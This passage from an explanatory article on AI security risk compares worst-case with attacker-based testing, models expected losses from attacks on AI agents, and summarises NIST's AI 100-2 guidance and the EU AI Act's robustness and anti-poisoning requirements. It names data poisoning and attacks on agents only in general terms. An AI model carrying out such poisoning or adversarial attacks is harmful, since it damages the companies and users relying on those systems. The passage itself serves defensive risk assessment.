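Tests modelled on observed attackers therefore suit decisions that a company can soon revise, such as which filter to install this month, where to assign its analysts or how sensitive to make an alarm. Worst-case tests are better for decisions that are hard to reverse or will outlast attackers' current tactics. Examples include publishing a model's parameters, pretraining on data that strangers could have altered, and designing a product around an agent that makes payments.

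A strong enough defence would also make λ much less important. If P were one in 100,000, the average loss would be only $2,000 a year, even with 400 campaigns a year and a loss of $500,000 per successful campaign, the highest values in the invented example. The AI agents in public competitions were nowhere near that secure, so companies using such agents also need to reduce the number of tries an attacker gets and the damage each success can do.

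### What official documents ask for

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its March taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, that current evaluations of generative models are useful but may underestimate weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck". Results can also change when someone invents a new attack or the developers train the model further.

NIST suggests continuing to evaluate models after release, which would keep estimates of s up to date. It also suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to attackers will produce malicious output. A company that follows the second suggestion limits what the model can reach, which reduces L without the company having to know λ or s.

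Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance, but it sets no maximum attack success rate.

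Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.
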